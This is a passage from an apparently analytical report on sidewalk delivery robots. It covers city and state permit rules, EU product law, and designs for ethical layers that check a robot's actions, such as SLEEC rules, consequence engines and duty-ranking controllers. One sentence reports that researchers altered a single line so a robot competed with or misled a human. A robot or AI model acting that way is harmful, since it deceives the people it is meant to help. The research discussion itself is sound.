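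Treating robots as a kind of pedestrian works less well for larger robots. DoorDash wants to run a robot called Dot in the bicycle lanes of San José, California. It is about five feet tall and travels at up to 20 mph (8.9 m/s), according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. World Journal's *法規研議中 聖荷西擬允許送貨機器人上路 引發公共安全爭議* gives its weight as 350 lb (159 kg), against 161 lb for a robot from Serve Robotics and 100 lb for an empty one from Coco Robotics. The people Dot meets will usually be cyclists, and a duty to yield to pedestrians does not protect them.

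### Where robots may go, and how fast

San Francisco allows robots on its pavements only for testing. Its code, San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, limits each company to three robots and the city to nine. A permit lasts 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions. Companies may test only in zones for production, design and repair businesses, away from streets the city identified as having many serious injuries. The pavement must have an effective width of six feet or have room for both the robot and disabled people's paths of travel. Before the city issues a permit, the company must post notices along the route for 20 days, and the city holds a public hearing.

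Chicago chose a looser trial. In 2022 its council defined the robots in law, allowed them on pavements and crossings, and banned any without a permit. It let two city departments set the detailed conditions, including the zones, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. One aim was to find out whether robots could work "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", a demanding standard because it covers people whom a robot delays without touching.

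Toronto banned delivery robots from all pavements and bicycle lanes in 2021, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Such a ban removes the need to decide how robots should yield or be supervised, but it also prevents them from delivering to people who have difficulty leaving home.

| Place | Legal status | Top speed on pavements | Who yields | Human supervision |
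|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Testing only | 3 mph (1.3 m/s) | Robot, to pedestrians and bicycles | A person within 30 feet |
| Chicago | Temporary pilot | 5 mph (2.2 m/s), by the companies' account | Left to the permit terms | Left to the permit terms |
| Florida | Allowed by statute | 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | Robot, to pedestrians | Active control or monitoring |
| Japan | Allowed after notification | 6 km/h (1.7 m/s) | Robot, to pedestrians | Remote operator |
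| Toronto | Banned | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

All of these limits apply to the robot's own speed, not the speed at which it and a pedestrian approach each other. If a child walks towards the robot at 1.1 m/s, they meet at about 2.4 m/s under San Francisco's limit and about 5.6 m/s under Florida's. Both are well above 1.41 m/s, the speed at which a child's risk of a skull fracture is 5% in the crash-test model. A robot that obeys the speed limit could therefore still do serious harm. Serve and Coco told CBS News that their robots slow down near pedestrians. If they do so reliably, that matters more than the maximum speed.

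Weight limits vary even more than speed limits. Pennsylvania's 2020 statute allows robots to weigh up to 550 lb (249 kg) without cargo, which is too heavy for a passer-by to drag off a dropped kerb.

### Who supervises, who pays and who must report

San Francisco requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet of the robot throughout a test. The operator can pull the robot aside for a wheelchair user its cameras have missed. Florida requires active control or monitoring, which a remote worker can provide, and the statute does not limit how many robots one worker may watch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026), Serve's robots complete most tasks alone and request help from a remote pilot or a local "robot wrangler" when they get stuck or someone attacks them. A robot that is blocking someone may not detect that it is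 stuck, and so may not request help.

San Francisco also requires general liability, automotive liability and workers' compensation insurance, and the operator must indemnify the city against claims over the robot. San José plans similar requirements. These provisions make it more likely that money is available for compensation, but they do not establish fault. An injured pedestrian may still have to show that the operator supervised the robot carelessly or that the manufacturer sold a defective one. Most of the evidence is in video and logs that the operator holds.

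In the United States, Auburn's municipal code gives an operator 24 hours to hand police all its video recordings and logs of an incident if its robot was "involved in or present for" the incident and it caused any personal injury, or property damage of $1,000 or more. The words "present for" would help in a case like the one in Tallinn, where the people who fell were inside a bus. An operator might argue that its robot had not injured them, but under Auburn's wording it would still have to hand over the footage. The operator does have to know that someone was hurt, though, and Starship maintains that its staff did not.

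Other cities differ in what they require companies to report. Chicago's permit terms require companies to report injuries. San Francisco's monthly reports must also include public complaints, malfunctions, breaches of the operating rules and collisions with street furniture. An incident that left a wheelchair user stranded in the road without injury could appear in San Francisco's reports but not in a list limited to injuries.

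Complaint lines can fill part of the gap. Chicago planned to consult complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency number, when it evaluated the pilot, according to Smart Cities Dive. But people need to know where to send a complaint and whom it concerns. San Francisco's requirement that every robot carry a unique identifier and the company's contact details helps with this. Even then, someone who has given up using a street may not complain about it, so a low count is weak evidence that the robots aren't causing problems.

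San Francisco can impose administrative fines of up to $1,000 a day for each violation, which is modest for a large company. The more serious sanction is losing the permit, which the city must revoke if a breach creates a significant risk to public safety. The company can then never get another.

Different rules may apply to robots inside business premises. In unincorporated San Mateo County, California, an ordinance in force since 29 October 2026 covers mobile autonomous robots in businesses that serve the public. According to National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!*, a trained supervisor must be on the premises whenever a robot works in a public area. If a business has reason to believe that a robot has harmed a person or an animal, it must stop using the robot at once and report the incident within five business days. A business that displaces staff must redeploy them for at least six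 months on equal or better pay, give them 60 days' notice and at least four weeks' severance, or pay a county fee that supports job transitions.

Permits do not displace other law, so a robot could comply with every condition of its pavement permit and still expose its operator to a lawsuit. Two class actions in Chicago accuse Coco and Serve of collecting facial and hand data in breach of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. Both companies deny the allegations, and Serve says its systems are not designed to identify individuals.

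### Glendale, San José and Chicago by December 2026

The three cities were at different stages. Glendale's council declined to adopt a moratorium on 14 July and voted 3–2 to develop rules for a pilot, Butcher reported in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*, although the Los Angeles Times had written in May that the city had imposed a moratorium. City staff had proposed 25 robots for each of two operators within a limited area. On 22 September the council adopted a one-year programme with 30 robots each, according to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. The companies must first reach agreements with the city, which can cancel them for cause or for convenience on 30 days' notice.

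San José published draft rules in July that would set a 5 mph speed limit on pavements and crossings and require annual permits and, for smaller robots, visibility flags. The flags also need a risk assessment, because a man in Chicago told CBS News that one had cut his eyelid when he stumbled over a robot. The draft does not cap the number of robots, but the city could withhold permits if there were too many. In August, Coco and Serve were still operating under informal understandings with the city. The council was due to consider the rules in September but appears not to have made a decision by December.

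Chicago had neither renewed its pilot nor ended it early, and the programme expires in May 2027 unless the council acts. Expansion had stopped in at least one area, after an alderman asked First Ward residents whether the pilot should expand. Nearly 84% of more than 750 responses strongly opposed sharing the pavements with the robots, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*, and Coco announced that it would stay within its existing area. People chose whether to respond, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of opinion across the ward, but it does show the council that many residents object.

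### European product law and the uninvolved person

In the European Union, the first duties fall on the manufacturer, before a robot reaches the street. The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027 and could cover delivery robots that fall outside the separate approval rules for road vehicles. It protects any "exposed person", meaning anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone in or around the machine, including passers-by as well as employees. Autonomous mobile machinery that works outside an enclosed, protected zone must detect nearby people and obstacles that could create a risk. A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely and stop it or move it to a safe position.

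The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, may add further duties when an AI system performs a safety function, such as detecting pedestrians, and product law requires an outside body to assess it. The duties for these "high-risk" systems include risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and reporting of serious incidents. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* covers this change. Manufacturers need to check the amended text to see whether these duties apply to machinery directly or through the Machinery Regulation.

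The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured bystander has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. These laws don't cover who goes first on a pavement, which remains a matter for national traffic law.

Delivery drones come under aviation law. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 defines an "uninvolved person" as someone who is not participating in the flight or is not aware of the operator's instructions and safety precautions. The law protects these people mainly by requiring distance and prior approval. Low-risk flights need no authorisation, but the drone must not fly over assemblies of people, and some classes must also keep a set horizontal distance from anyone uninvolved. A delivery flight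 beyond the pilot's sight normally requires an assessment of the risk to people on the ground and the authority's approval. The regulation defines an assembly as a gathering too dense for people to move away, rather than by a number of people. Pavement law could use the same test, because a wheelchair user between a wall and a kerb is also unable to move away.

### Local permits or uniform permission

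Operators would prefer a single permissive rule covering a wide area. Serve works in 20 American cities, and its chief executive, Ali Kashani, told the Los Angeles Times that more than 20 states had broadly permitted pavement robots while municipalities added their own limits on speed, weight and which streets robots may use. Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood, which are close together, each regulate operating areas, parking, insurance and data differently. Each difference gives operators another map or configuration to maintain and more chances to make a mistake. San Francisco also requires an attendant within 30 feet, which removes much of the labour saving that makes a robot worth running. A city that never allows more than nine robots will learn little about how a fleet affects a busy street.

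Operators also claim public benefits that restrictions would reduce. A Serve representative told Glendale's council that 20,000 robot deliveries since January 2025 meant 20,000 fewer car trips. That is true only if every order would otherwise have gone by car, and most of Serve's trips are shorter than 1.5 miles. The mayor, Ardy Kassakhian, objected to the robots partly because they discourage people from going out to collect a meal, and some of those people might have walked. Serve also told CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom* that over 99% of deliveries went smoothly. Out of 17,000 deliveries, up to 170 could still have had problems, and a robot can deliver on time after blocking someone on the way.

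The case for local control is that a state legislature cannot know which pavements are 1.8 m wide or which blocks have only one dropped kerb, but a city can find out. A city council also answers to the people who walk there. One resident asked San José's officials what the public would get in exchange for ceding its paths to private companies, and a city that grants permits can bargain over those terms. It can demand data, cap the number of robots or, like Glendale, withdraw on a month's notice. The organiser of the Chicago petition, which had more than 4,600 names by October, wants the city to publish its findings on safety and accessibility and hold a hearing on them. This seems a minimum for any pilot, since residents cannot judge one without seeing its results.

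The two positions are easier to reconcile than the council debates suggest. There is no reason for rules on brakes, insurance and the format of incident reports to differ between cities, and a common report format would let cities compare operators. Limits on streets, robot numbers and operating hours do need to reflect local conditions. A state law that set the technical requirements but left those limits to cities would address much of the operators' complaint. If the law overrode cities altogether, it would take these decisions away from the authority best placed to protect people who have no room to step aside for a robot.

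### The rules applied to the narrow pavement

In the invented pavement example, the rules in San Francisco, Florida and Japan all require the robot to yield to the wheelchair user. A recorded voice asking the wheelchair user to let the robot pass would seem to conflict with that duty. The rules also cap the robot's speed, but the caps are too high for a gap of 10 cm.

The result under San Francisco's width rule is less certain. The pavement is 3 cm narrower than the required six feet (1.83 m). It might still qualify under the alternative test, because one robot and the wheelchair fit side by side, but two robots abreast would fail. Whether the street is suitable therefore depends on how many robots arrive together and where they stop. The cap on each company's robots does not prevent three from meeting there, but the city's public works director may set a minimum distance between robots.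 If the narrow stretch is 30 m long, a minimum of more than 30 m would keep a second robot out until the first had left.

A duty to yield leaves open where the robot should stop. If it stops in the middle of the path, the wheelchair user still cannot get through. Florida's ban on unreasonable interference and the Illinois bill's wording on blocked rights of way would probably both cover this. But an official or a court would apply that wording after the event, and the robot's controller must be programmed beforehand with a distance to keep from the wall.

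The rules are vaguer still about time. San José's draft would give companies "a reasonable amount of time" to remove a robot that freezes and blocks a public area. LADOT, the Los Angeles transport department, defines a robot that stands inactive for up to an hour as "dwelling" and a longer stop as "parking" in its *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021). An hour may be a sensible unit for managing kerb space, but a wheelchair user in the road needs a robot that is in the way to move within seconds. The rules also don't specify how long a robot should keep yielding to a stream of pedestrians before it turns back, even though the waiting robot may itself become an obstruction.

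None of these provisions makes an exception for urgent cargo. San Francisco's code bans hazardous materials but gives no priority to medicine, and a robot has none of the privileges that traffic law grants an ambulance. For an urgent delivery, the operator may choose a wider street, send the robot earlier or send a person instead, but a robot on the pavement must give way whatever it is carrying.

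## Checking a robot's action before it acts

Traffic law does not specify how much width a delivery robot must keep free, where it should wait or for how long. Engineers can settle these points in an ethical layer, which checks each action before the robot carries it out. The layer can look up which written rule fits the situation, or simulate each possible action and compare the results. One industrial design does both. Researchers have tried these designs on a care robot, on small laboratory robots and in computer models of a train and a factory. These tests show how an ethical layer works, but are weak evidence of how one would perform on a busy pavement.

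### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule specifies a trigger, the response the robot must make, and the exceptions in which it must do something else. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) follows the method of the researchers who introduced these rules. A team starts with the moral principles that matter in the robot's setting and lists what the robot can do. The team writes a basic rule wherever an ability is relevant to a principle. Experts and stakeholders then look for situations in which the rule would give a bad result, and the team adds an exception or another rule for each one. They repeat this until nobody raises a new concern.

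For the narrow pavement, the principle could be that a robot must not take away another person's way through. The relevant abilities are measuring free width, stopping and choosing another route. That gives a first rule:

```
RULE P1
IF a person is approaching AND the next move would leave less than 0.9 m
THEN wait outside the narrow stretch
```

Someone from a hospital pharmacy might then ask for special treatment for medicines:

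```
RULE P2
IF the parcel is urgent medicine
THEN keep moving along the planned route
```

P1 and P2 each look reasonable alone, but they can conflict. Suppose a robot carrying medicine reaches the 1.8 m pavement, where another robot from the fleet is standing beside the wall and the wheelchair user is coming the other way. Overtaking would put the two robots side by side and leave only 0.6 m of pavement clear. P1 requires the medicine robot to wait, while P2 requires it to keep moving.

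The team can remove the conflict by merging the two rules and turning the medicine into an exception:

```
RULE P3
IF a person is approaching AND the next move would leave less than 0.9 m
THEN wait outside the narrow stretch
UNLESS the parcel is urgent medicine
   IN WHICH CASE take another street
UNLESS no other street is open
   IN WHICH CASE wait outside the narrow stretch AND alert the remote staff
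```

P3 gets the medicine moving sooner where possible without disadvantaging the wheelchair user, and it complies with the legal duty to yield.

The order of the exceptions matters because, in the scheme that De Sanctis and colleagues use, a later exception overrides an earlier one but takes effect only if every condition before it also holds. If an engineer added "unless the person is stuck in the road, in which case back away from the kerb" to the end of P3, the robot would back away only when it was carrying urgent medicine and no other street was open. A robot carrying lunch would stay where it was, so an emergency response needs its own rule.

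Under one of the rules in the study, when a patient stops exercising, a care robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. The last case in the rule is a physical problem, for which the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they acknowledge that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems.

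### Finding conflicts and gaps

Software can search a rule set for conflicts if engineers first define what counts as a conflict. In the 2026 study, a compiler translates the rules into an abstract state machine, a mathematical model that determines the required responses from the current conditions. One check is for rules that set the same output to different values, and another is for rules that can never take effect.

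Neither check would catch the clash between P1 and P2. Waiting and moving are separate outputs, so the model could switch both on without a contradiction. The engineer has to add an invariant, which is a statement that must hold in every state. Here, the invariant is that the robot must never be required to wait and keep moving at the same time. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote a similar invariant for opening and closing a door. A simulator can then try many random combinations of conditions and report any that break the invariant.

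Gaps are harder to find. P3 does not cover a robot that is already inside the narrow stretch when the wheelchair user enters and so cannot wait outside. A further rule could require the robot to move to within 0.3 m of the wall in five seconds or else alert the remote staff. But P3 could still require it to wait outside at the same time. The engineer can avoid this conflict by limiting P3's scope to robots outside the narrow stretch and the new rule's scope to robots inside it.

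A program cannot detect a concern that nobody has written as a condition, so the team depends on the people it consults to raise those concerns. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, all academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. The interviews improved the rule set. Under one revised rule, a robot that would normally close the door for a patient who values privacy asks first when the room is too warm. But no patients or nurses took part, and they might have noticed different problems. A team writing pavement rules would need to include wheelchair users and blind pedestrians.

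A rule set can also pass every check and be unfair. If the first exception in P3 let a robot carrying urgent medicine push through, the rules would still be consistent, but the wheelchair user would have to back out of the street.

### Enforcing the rules on a running robot

De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcer, a program that runs alongside the robot's own controller and applies the rules as the robot works. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions that appear in the rules. For instance, a temperature of 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm". The enforcer passes the conditions to a server, which runs the rule model and returns the required responses. Another component translates these responses into tasks. Once the robot reaches a stable state in which it can change tasks safely, it carries out the new tasks before whatever it had planned.

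Because the rules are in a separate model, staff can replace them without rewriting the controller or switching the robot off. A delivery operator could do this when a robot crosses into a city with different rules, or when a complaint reveals a bad exception.

In the study's scenario, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. Nine rules cover matters such as privacy, medical data, snacks between meals and waking a patient who is asleep at mealtime. De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and worked out beforehand which response the rules required in each. The enforcer produced the expected response in all 750.

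In these tests, however, software stood in for the robot's perception and movements. A small wheeled robot, a Turtlebot 4, ran the test program, while the enforcer ran on a separate workstation connected by Wi-Fi. The perfect score shows that the system chooses the right responses to known conditions, but not that a robot could tell whether a patient was in pain or whether the person ahead could step off a kerb.

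The enforcer took 76.1 milliseconds to respond on average and 104 at most. A delivery robot moving at 2.2 m/s travels about 17 cm in the average time and 23 cm in the longest. That distance hardly matters when the robot is deciding whether to enter a 30 m stretch of pavement, but it matters a good deal when the robot has only 10 cm of clearance on either side.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran another 5,500 test cases on artificial sets of up to 60 rules, with up to 20 clauses in each rule. The rule server's processing time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, but was still below 300 milliseconds with around 300 clauses. The largest published set they considered has 39 rules for a car, and an artificial set of about that size took 15 milliseconds. Delays would become a problem only if an operator added exceptions for every street and customer.

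They also tried the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, which responded correctly in a demonstration. That prototype did not yet implement time limits, so it could not have enforced the five-second deadline in the pavement example.

### Simulating what would happen next

Rules can cover only the situations their writers foresaw. A consequence engine instead works out the likely results of each action while the robot is running. Robohub's *Ethical robots* describes the basic cycle, in which the robot generates the actions open to it, tests each in an internal model of itself and its surroundings, and rules out the unsafe ones. The ordinary controller then chooses among the rest. To turn this safety device into an ethical one, the designers add predictions of what will happen to the people nearby, so the robot can also select an action because it protects somebody.

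Winfield, Blum and Liu tested the idea on real robots in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014). A second robot played a human unknowingly heading into danger. The robot with the consequence engine sometimes put itself at risk to keep the "human" from harm. In another set of trials, two "humans" headed for danger at once. New Scientist reported that in 14 of 33 runs the robot saved neither because it took too long to choose. In other runs it saved one, and in a few it saved both.

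A system that compares its options afresh every moment is prone to this kind of dithering. If two people are in nearly equal danger, a small change in position can reverse the ranking of the robot's options and make it turn round. A delivery robot between two approaching pedestrians could hesitate in the same way and block both. Engineers could give extra weight to the action already under way, but the robot would then be slower to abandon a bad one.

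In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not expect an ethicist to accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

A later experiment shows how such an engine can turn a prediction into a decision. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, put two humanoid Nao robots in a small arena with two buttons on the floor. One played a human who did not know which button was correct. The other did know, and it could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. About once a second, its software inferred from the direction of the "human's" movement which button they were heading for, predicted where both robots would end up after each of the five actions, and scored each result with the formula

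q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance between the "human" and the wrong button. The score is 0.08 if they end up on that button, 0.5 at a distance of 0.25 and over 0.99 at a distance of 1. The layer overrode the robot's current behaviour only if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2. When the "human" walked towards the wrong button, the robot waved and pointed to the right one. Otherwise it left them alone. By changing a single line of this code, Vanderelst and Winfield also made the robot compete with the "human" or mislead them into losing, which shows that an ethical layer can be turned to harmful ends.

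### A layer that ranks duties and keeps a record

A single score is quick to compute, but it doesn't explain why the robot acted as it did. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, kept the simulation and replaced the score with a ranked list of considerations. The robot's controller suggests tasks to their ethical layer, which has four modules. The simulation module predicts the result of each task, and the decision module compares the results. If every suggestion would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds new tasks, such as walking to a point where the robot can intercept the person. A recorder, which they call an ethical black box, logs the options, their predicted results and the reasoning behind the choice.

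The planner makes the layer proactive by letting it propose actions itself. A layer that can only veto cannot help when all the controller's suggestions are bad. In an earlier version, the controller suggested every square of a grid as a possible destination, which was feasible only because the setting was so simple.

Bremner and colleagues ranked the options by Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which they used as a convenient example and did not endorse. The decision module first compares how close each option would bring the human to danger, then, if needed, how well each carries out a human order, and finally how close each would bring the robot to danger. Each comparison has a threshold for "good enough". An option that meets the threshold beats one that doesn't. If neither meets it, the better one wins. If both meet it, they count as equal, and the module moves on to the next comparison.

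To apply this procedure to the narrow pavement, suppose the first consideration is the width left for the wheelchair user and the second is the delay to the customer. Driving down the middle leaves 0.6 m on either side, which fails a threshold of 0.9 m. Driving 10 cm from the wall leaves 1.1 m, and waiting outside leaves the full 1.8 m. Both pass, so the module compares the delays and sends the robot along the wall. If an engineer raises the threshold to 1.2 m, the robot waits and the wheelchair user does not have to squeeze past. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds is partly an ethical decision, and they consider it an advantage that people can see and question the thresholds.

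In experiments by Bremner and colleagues, two Nao robots moved around a 3 m by 2.5 m arena containing one "dangerous" object and one "safe" one. One robot had the ethical layer and the other played the human. Four cameras around the arena tracked the robots and objects 30 times a second, so the ethical robot did not have to find anyone with its own sensors. Each of the five experiments was a single trial, which the researchers describe as representative of several.

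When the "human" stood still, the ethical robot avoided the dangerous object even though its own goal was there, but it walked to the object if the "human" had ordered it to. When the "human" headed for danger, the robot intercepted them, even at some risk to itself or when it had orders to go elsewhere, and then returned to its goal or orders. In the last experiment, an additional rule favoured plans that gave the robot more time to wait at the meeting point. With this rule, the robot met the "human" on their path instead of approaching from the side as it had in earlier trials.

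The predictions were often slightly wrong. The simulation assumed that the "human" walked in a straight line to an object, did not know which object was dangerous, and stopped whenever the robot came within 0.5 m. Its estimates of the robots' travel times were also inaccurate. The layer compensated by replanning about once a second, and the 1.5 m danger threshold left a 0.5 m margin around the zone that counted as dangerous.

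These corrections worked partly because everything moved slowly. The "human" moved at 0.02 m/s and the ethical robot at 0.04 m/s, so the robot covered 4 cm in the one second between decisions. In that time, a delivery robot at 2.2 m/s would cover 2.2 m, more than the width of the pavement. Pedestrians also turn into doorways, stop to talk, or walk straight at a robot because they expect it to move aside.

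On a pavement, this design could also obstruct the people it is meant to protect. The ethical robot saved the "human", played by another robot, by getting in its way, which triggered that robot's collision avoidance and made it stop. The ethical robot's list of considerations included danger, orders and walking distance, but not the freedom of the "human" to go where it wanted. A delivery robot with the same list could block a dropped kerb to protect a wheelchair user from a busy junction. The designers would have to add blocked passage as a separate harm and rank it against the others.

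### Duties first, simulation where they run out

In *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021) propose an ethical controller that combines fixed duties with simulated consequences. The systems in the title are factories, trains and other installations in which machines, software and people work together. The controller first classifies each combination of an event and the system's current state, then follows one of three strategies.

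If the situation is normal and poses no ethical risk, the controller applies an ordinary safety filter, such as a speed limit. In a familiar situation that poses an ethical risk, it applies duties that the designers have written down. If the duties permit several actions, or if no action satisfies them all, the controller runs simulations on a digital twin, a computer model of the installation that uses data from its sensors, and selects the action with the best predicted result. If the classifier does not recognise the situation, no specific duty applies, so the controller simulates a set of default behaviours and chooses the best.

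Whenever the controller relies on consequences, it records how it reached the decision. Designers can later review the record, approve or correct the decision, and add the situation to the classifier of every machine in a fleet. Trentesaux and Karnouskos want this process to make the default behaviours rarer.

If the street were empty, a robot on the narrow pavement would need only the safety filter. If a wheelchair user approached, the duty to yield would apply. Waiting and taking another street would both satisfy it, so the robot could use a simulation to choose the one that delays the delivery less. If part of a shopfront had just fallen across the pavement and people were climbing over it, the classifier might not recognise the situation, and the robot would have to compare defaults such as stopping, pulling in beside the wall and backing out.

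The main example is a driverless train that catches fire in a tunnel with 90 passengers on board. A simple duty to stop in case of fire does not specify where to stop, so the designers allow three versions of it. The digital twin simulates how the fire spreads and how the passengers try to escape.

| Rule | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stop immediately | 63 | 27 |
| Stop at the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
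| Stop 300 m beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |

The controller chooses the end of the tunnel. The duties determine which actions it may consider, and the number of casualties decides between them.

Another example tests the strategy for unfamiliar situations. In the simulation, two fires break out at once in a factory with 37 workers, although the designers had planned for only one. If the controller only sounds the alarm and opens all the doors, 9 workers die. If it directs everyone to one exit, 5 die using the west exit, 16 using the north and 25 using the east.

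Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn against taking these figures literally. Their models of fire and human behaviour are very simple. They count a worker as dead once the temperature passes a threshold, and they assume that everybody follows the controller's advice. With models this rough, the difference between 6 and 7 casualties on the train is meaningless. The factory figures do show how much harm a wrong prediction could do. If a faulty sensor led the controller to recommend the east exit, 25 workers would die, compared with 9 with a plain alarm and no advice.

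The arrangement also has a moral weakness, because duties bind the controller only while some action satisfies them. When none does, the controller calculates which action does the least total harm, and harm to the person whom a duty protected counts as only one part of that total. This could happen often on a crowded pavement, where a robot hemmed in by people may be unable to avoid obstructing somebody.

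### When the robot misses a person or predicts wrongly

All three designs check the robot's next move or task. They need different information and fail in different ways. Morally evaluating a whole delivery plan requires other methods.

| | Enforced SLEEC rules | Consequence engine | Industrial ethical controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must know | Whether each condition in the rules holds | Where people are, where they are going and what could harm them | The type of situation, the duties that apply, and a model of the site and the people in it |
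| Speed in tests | 76 milliseconds per response on average | About one decision a second | No figure given |
| If it misses a person | The rule does not take effect | The simulation leaves the person out, so a harmful action looks safe | It may treat the situation as normal and apply only the safety filter |
| If a prediction is wrong | The error matters only where a condition contains a prediction, such as the width that would remain | The robot takes the wrong action until a later simulation corrects it | It may send people towards danger |

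If the sensors miss a person, none of these layers will protect them, and the software won't signal an error. The log would look reassuring, because it would record a sensible decision for an empty pavement. A robot therefore still needs fixed limits, such as a low top speed, whichever layer it has.

Designers can also reduce how much the robot has to recognise. P3 applies to any approaching person, so the robot need not identify a wheelchair. People on foot will sometimes get more room than they need, and deliveries will take a little longer, but a wheelchair user can still get through even if the camera mistakes them for someone pushing a trolley. The robot also needs to collect less detail about people's bodies. Trentesaux and Karnouskos raise a similar privacy concern about their own controller, which has to track people's locations.

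A consequence engine can guard against wrong predictions by running more often, keeping larger margins or simulating several things that a pedestrian might do next. Each of these takes computing time or makes the robot more hesitant. Trentesaux and Karnouskos note that a simulation in an emergency has to be fast and continue as the situation develops. A robot that needs a second to compare its options should do so before it enters a narrow stretch, and use a simple brake that needs no simulation for sudden hazards.

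### Does a delivery robot need an ethical layer?

A safety engineer might object that none of this requires machine ethics. Keeping 0.9 m free is a clearance requirement, which a route planner can enforce as it enforces a speed limit. Any hazard analysis that considered wheelchair users would have produced the same requirement. An extra layer is one more program that can fail, and it may also slow the robot's responses and require it to observe passers-by more closely.

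There is also a moral objection. A company that presents its robot as a moral agent can more easily blame the robot for blocking a dropped kerb, even though the company chose the settings. Vanderelst and Winfield, who build ethical robots themselves, call robots tools and insist that humans are always responsible for how robots behave.

Defenders of ethical layers mostly accept that point and deny that their designs conflict with it. Bremner and colleagues claim only that a robot's reasoning should take ethical considerations into account, not that the robot must be a full moral agent. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* includes a similarly modest defence, that such a robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration without being able to choose the right action all things considered. The log answers the worry about blame better than either statement. If it shows that the robot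 squeezed past because the threshold was 0.9 m, investigators can ask who chose 0.9 m. That helps only if outsiders can read the log, and Bremner and colleagues argue that such records should be open to outside scrutiny.

Trentesaux and Karnouskos reply to the safety engineer that machine ethics covers more than safety, including privacy, politeness and altruism. Safety engineering does usually have a narrower scope, but this does not establish the need for a separate component. An ethical risk assessment can list blocked passage and loss of privacy as hazards, which engineers can then address in the ordinary controller.

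Bremner and colleagues argue more convincingly that doing nothing can also cause harm. A conventional safety system typically responds to danger by stopping, which would not have helped the wheelchair user in Pittsburgh. Even so, an engineer could program an ordinary controller to move the robot off the kerb when someone is waiting to use it.

The practical argument for separation seems more convincing. Engineers can test an ethical layer separately from the rest of the robot and formally prove some of its properties. They can also change its rules without changing the steering. This matters to an operator that works in many cities and has to show each of them how its robots yield. Engineers use shields on trained systems for a related reason, since a shield is easier to inspect than everything the system has learned.

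The experiments do not settle the dispute, because none of them compared a robot with an ethical layer to one with a good ordinary controller and the same information and requirements. The train example comes closest, with 6 casualties against 27. But a designer could discover the rule "stop at the end of the tunnel" in a simulation years earlier and write it into a conventional safety system. The example is therefore a good argument for simulating emergencies, but a weaker one for running the simulation on board during a fire.

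A clearance rule in the route planner would probably work as well as any of these layers for a single robot carrying groceries along a narrow pavement. A separate layer is more useful when requirements conflict, as they do when the parcel is medicine. Somebody then has to decide which requirement takes priority, and a city official can check that decision more easily in a rule like P3 than in a route planner's settings.

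## Choosing a delivery plan by moral principles

Rule P3 makes a robot wait if a person is approaching and its next move would leave less than 0.9 m of pavement. Suppose one of the fleet's robots has broken down beside the kerb on the 1.8 m pavement, and a second robot is bringing medicine to a patient whose front door opens onto the same stretch. The second robot drives to the door, stops against the wall and waits for the patient to come down. Nobody is approaching at the time, so P3 never applies. A minute later the wheelchair user arrives and finds a gap of 0.6 m between the two robots. Driving along an empty pavement, stopping at a customer's door and waiting for the customer are each acceptable, but here together they block the wheelchair user's way.

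Checking one action at a time can also rule out a good plan. A robot that backs out of the narrow stretch to let someone through delays its own delivery, and nobody benefits until the person has passed. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel apply the utilitarian test to the whole plan, because a machine that judged each action in isolation could never accept a temporary loss, even one needed for the best final result.

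### A delivery as a planning problem

In automated planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A state gives a value to every variable in the model, such as the robot's position. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which change some of the variables. Lindner and colleagues add to this standard description events outside the robot's control that can happen at fixed times. They also give every action and every fact a number for its moral value, which is negative for bad, zero for neutral and positive for good.

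The medicine delivery needs three variables: where the robot is, whether it has delivered the medicine, and whether the wheelchair user's path is blocked.

| Action or event | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the door | The robot is at the corner | The robot is at the door |
| Hand over | The robot is at the door | The patient has the medicine |
| Wait | None | None |
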